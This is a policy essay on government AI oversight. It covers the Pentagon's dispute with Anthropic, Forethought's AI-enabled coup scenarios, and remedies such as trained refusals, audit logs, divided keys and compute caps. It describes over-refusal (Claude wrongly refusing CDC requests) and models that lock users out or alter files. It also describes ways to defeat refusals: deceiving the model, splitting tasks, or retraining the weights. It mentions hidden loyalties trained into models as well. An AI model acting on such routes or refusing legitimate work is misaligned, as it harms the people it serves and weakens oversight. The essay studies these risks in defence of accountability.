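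Appeals court judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design a later Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press). The Pentagon tests every new version before using it, but a test can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations, so the fear has some basis. But the ruling is too broad. Every AI developer shapes its models in training, so by this reasoning any of them could count as a risk as soon as it disagreed with the Pentagon. Judge Karen Henderson made a similar point in her dissent, warning that Anthropic's successor would have to accept Hegseth's terms or face the same label.

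The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work. As of September, officials expected to move all classified work to other models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In a legal brief, seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", Vincent reported on 21 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three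 major cases since 2018.

### Orders that used to need people

A ruler who wants to do something illegal normally needs many people's help. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but commanders of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. In 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy resigned instead. The next official in line carried out the order, but the resignations had already alerted the country.

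*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, argues that AI could remove this check. A leader could replace reluctant officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone could also train a hidden loyalty into a model that thousands of agencies then use. Or a small group could keep the best models to itself and use them to out-plan everyone else.

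Surveillance shows the difference in scale. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees, roughly one for every 180 citizens. The same ratio in the United States would require about 1.9 million people, and a government could hardly hire that many in secret or count on them all to keep quiet. A datacentre with 1,000 racks supplies between 150,000 and 1.5 million worker-equivalents, by the earlier estimate for agents on long tasks, so between two and 13 such datacentres would match that workforce.

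The argument has limits. Agents can read messages, but people still have to make the arrests, and they can refuse until robots can do that job. Human refusal was never dependable, since plenty of soldiers and clerks have carried out atrocities. AI could also help honest officials spot illegal patterns across large numbers of orders. The danger is greatest in work that agents can already do alone, such as surveillance, hacking and propaganda, and it will appear there well before it appears in the army.

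### Models that refuse

The most direct remedy is to train models to refuse clearly illegal orders, as a good officer would. Developers can reward a model in training for declining such orders, and testers can then try to trick it into obeying. Every copy of the model has the refusal trained into its weights, so a ruler can't get around it by looking for a more obedient copy.

Because every copy of the model is the same, a trick that works on one works on all of them. An official can lie to the model, for instance by describing a list of journalists as suspected terrorists, or divide an illegal project into a thousand tasks that each look harmless. A government with access to the weights can also train the model to stop refusing, usually at a small fraction of the cost of building it.

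Wrong refusals also matter. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's legitimate requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. If an agency sends a million requests a day and the model wrongly refuses one in 1,000, staff face 1,000 wrong refusals a day. Models should therefore refuse only a few grave acts, and should do no more than decline. An official can still do a refused job by hand and answer for it, but a model that locks users out or secretly alters their files has taken some power for itself.

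Somebody has to choose those acts. AFPI, a think tank close to the administration, supported the Pentagon in the appeals court and objects to a supplier having "a private veto over lawful operations". The objection is reasonable, because a company's terms can change with its owners and voters have no say in them. But competition weakens the supplier's veto, because an agency can go to another company if one refuses to help. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and NSPM-11 orders agencies to buy from several.

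A statute would answer both concerns. Congress could list the acts that any government AI must refuse, such as targeting people for their political views or helping an official defy a court. The limits would apply to every supplier and come from elected lawmakers. The Pentagon could test the limits in advance so that commanders would not first discover them in battle.

### Records, keys and budgets

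Logs of AI use can help catch misuse that the AI fails to refuse. The version of Claude made for government work gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the scoring could not block requests. Keeping a secret military log from a contractor is reasonable if someone independent reads it. An agency's inspector general could read it, but President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night in January 2025. It would be safer to give a copy to the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress and whose head the president cannot dismiss. Its staff could use AI agents to search thousands of small tasks for patterns that would reveal an illegal project divided among them.

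Dividing authority can help stop misuse before it happens. A system could require one agency to request an operation, a second to release the data and a judge to approve searches of Americans' records, each with a separate digital key. This offers little protection if the president can quickly replace both agency heads, so at least one key should belong to another branch of government.

Congress could also cap the computing time an agency may spend on Americans' data. It has always restrained agencies partly by limiting how many people it pays for, but that limit no longer works when AI agents can do the work of staff. A cap on computing time would restore the restraint. Officials could still misuse the time they were allowed, but they could not watch everyone at once.

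Courts can order the government to stop, but they work slowly and can act only on problems brought to them. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their messages. In Anthropic's case, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, citing the war. The court did not rule until September, after the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude had passed, and a small company might not have survived the wait.

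Legislators have had even less success with Minab. They demanded the Pentagon's findings on the school strike in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*) and got nothing public for at least four months. The Pentagon faces no automatic consequence for ignoring such a demand. Congress could instead set a deadline in the defence budget and withhold money for the targeting system until the Pentagon reports, as it sometimes does with other programmes.

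### Who should own the most capable systems

All these checks would work differently if the government owned the models instead of buying from private companies, as it does now. It could share control, as it does at nuclear laboratories such as Los Alamos, which it owns and a contractor runs. Or it could nationalise the leading developers and merge them into one project, which some strategists want in order to beat China.

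| | Private companies under contract | Public–private partnership | Nationalised project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Uneven, with several sites to attack | Government vetting and protection for company staff | Strongest protection, but one theft or hidden flaw affects everything |
| Speed | Fast, because companies compete and sell to the public | Some delay for clearances and shared decisions | Slow merger, then far more compute in one place |
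| Risk of abuse | Executives gain power, and officials can bully suppliers | Company and officials may cover for each other | Whoever runs the government controls the only frontier models |

The strongest argument for nationalisation is security. If five companies each have a 10 per cent chance a year of a spy stealing their model weights, and the risks are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance a year of at least one theft. A single project would be safer even if its risk were 30 per cent, three times that of any one company. To get some of this benefit without changing ownership, NSPM-11 offers willing companies help with vetting staff, testing defences and protecting datacentres.

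Merging five equal developers would give one project five times the compute each has now, which is about a year and a half of growth at the present rate. The merger might take much of that time. Some researchers would leave, and Congress would have to replace the money that companies now earn from customers.

The risk of abuse is a stronger argument against a single national project than against other arrangements. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, concludes that centralising development would probably be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing companies can examine each other's models for hidden loyalties, and they can publicly refuse a government request, as Anthropic did. If staff in a secret national project refused, the government would handle it privately as a personnel matter.

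Private ownership is dangerous too, because a chief executive who commands millions of digital workers and answers to no voters could also abuse that power. It also gives a company less protection from the government than it seems to, since Hegseth threatened to use the law to take Claude's services without buying any shares. For now, the most defensible arrangement is probably several private developers that get government help with security and are bound, like their customers, by legal limits. If one model pulled far ahead, competition would no longer restrain its owner, and the case for public control would be much stronger. Even then, Congress should not let the officials who use the model approve changes to its training, because one retraining run could remove every refusal from every copy.
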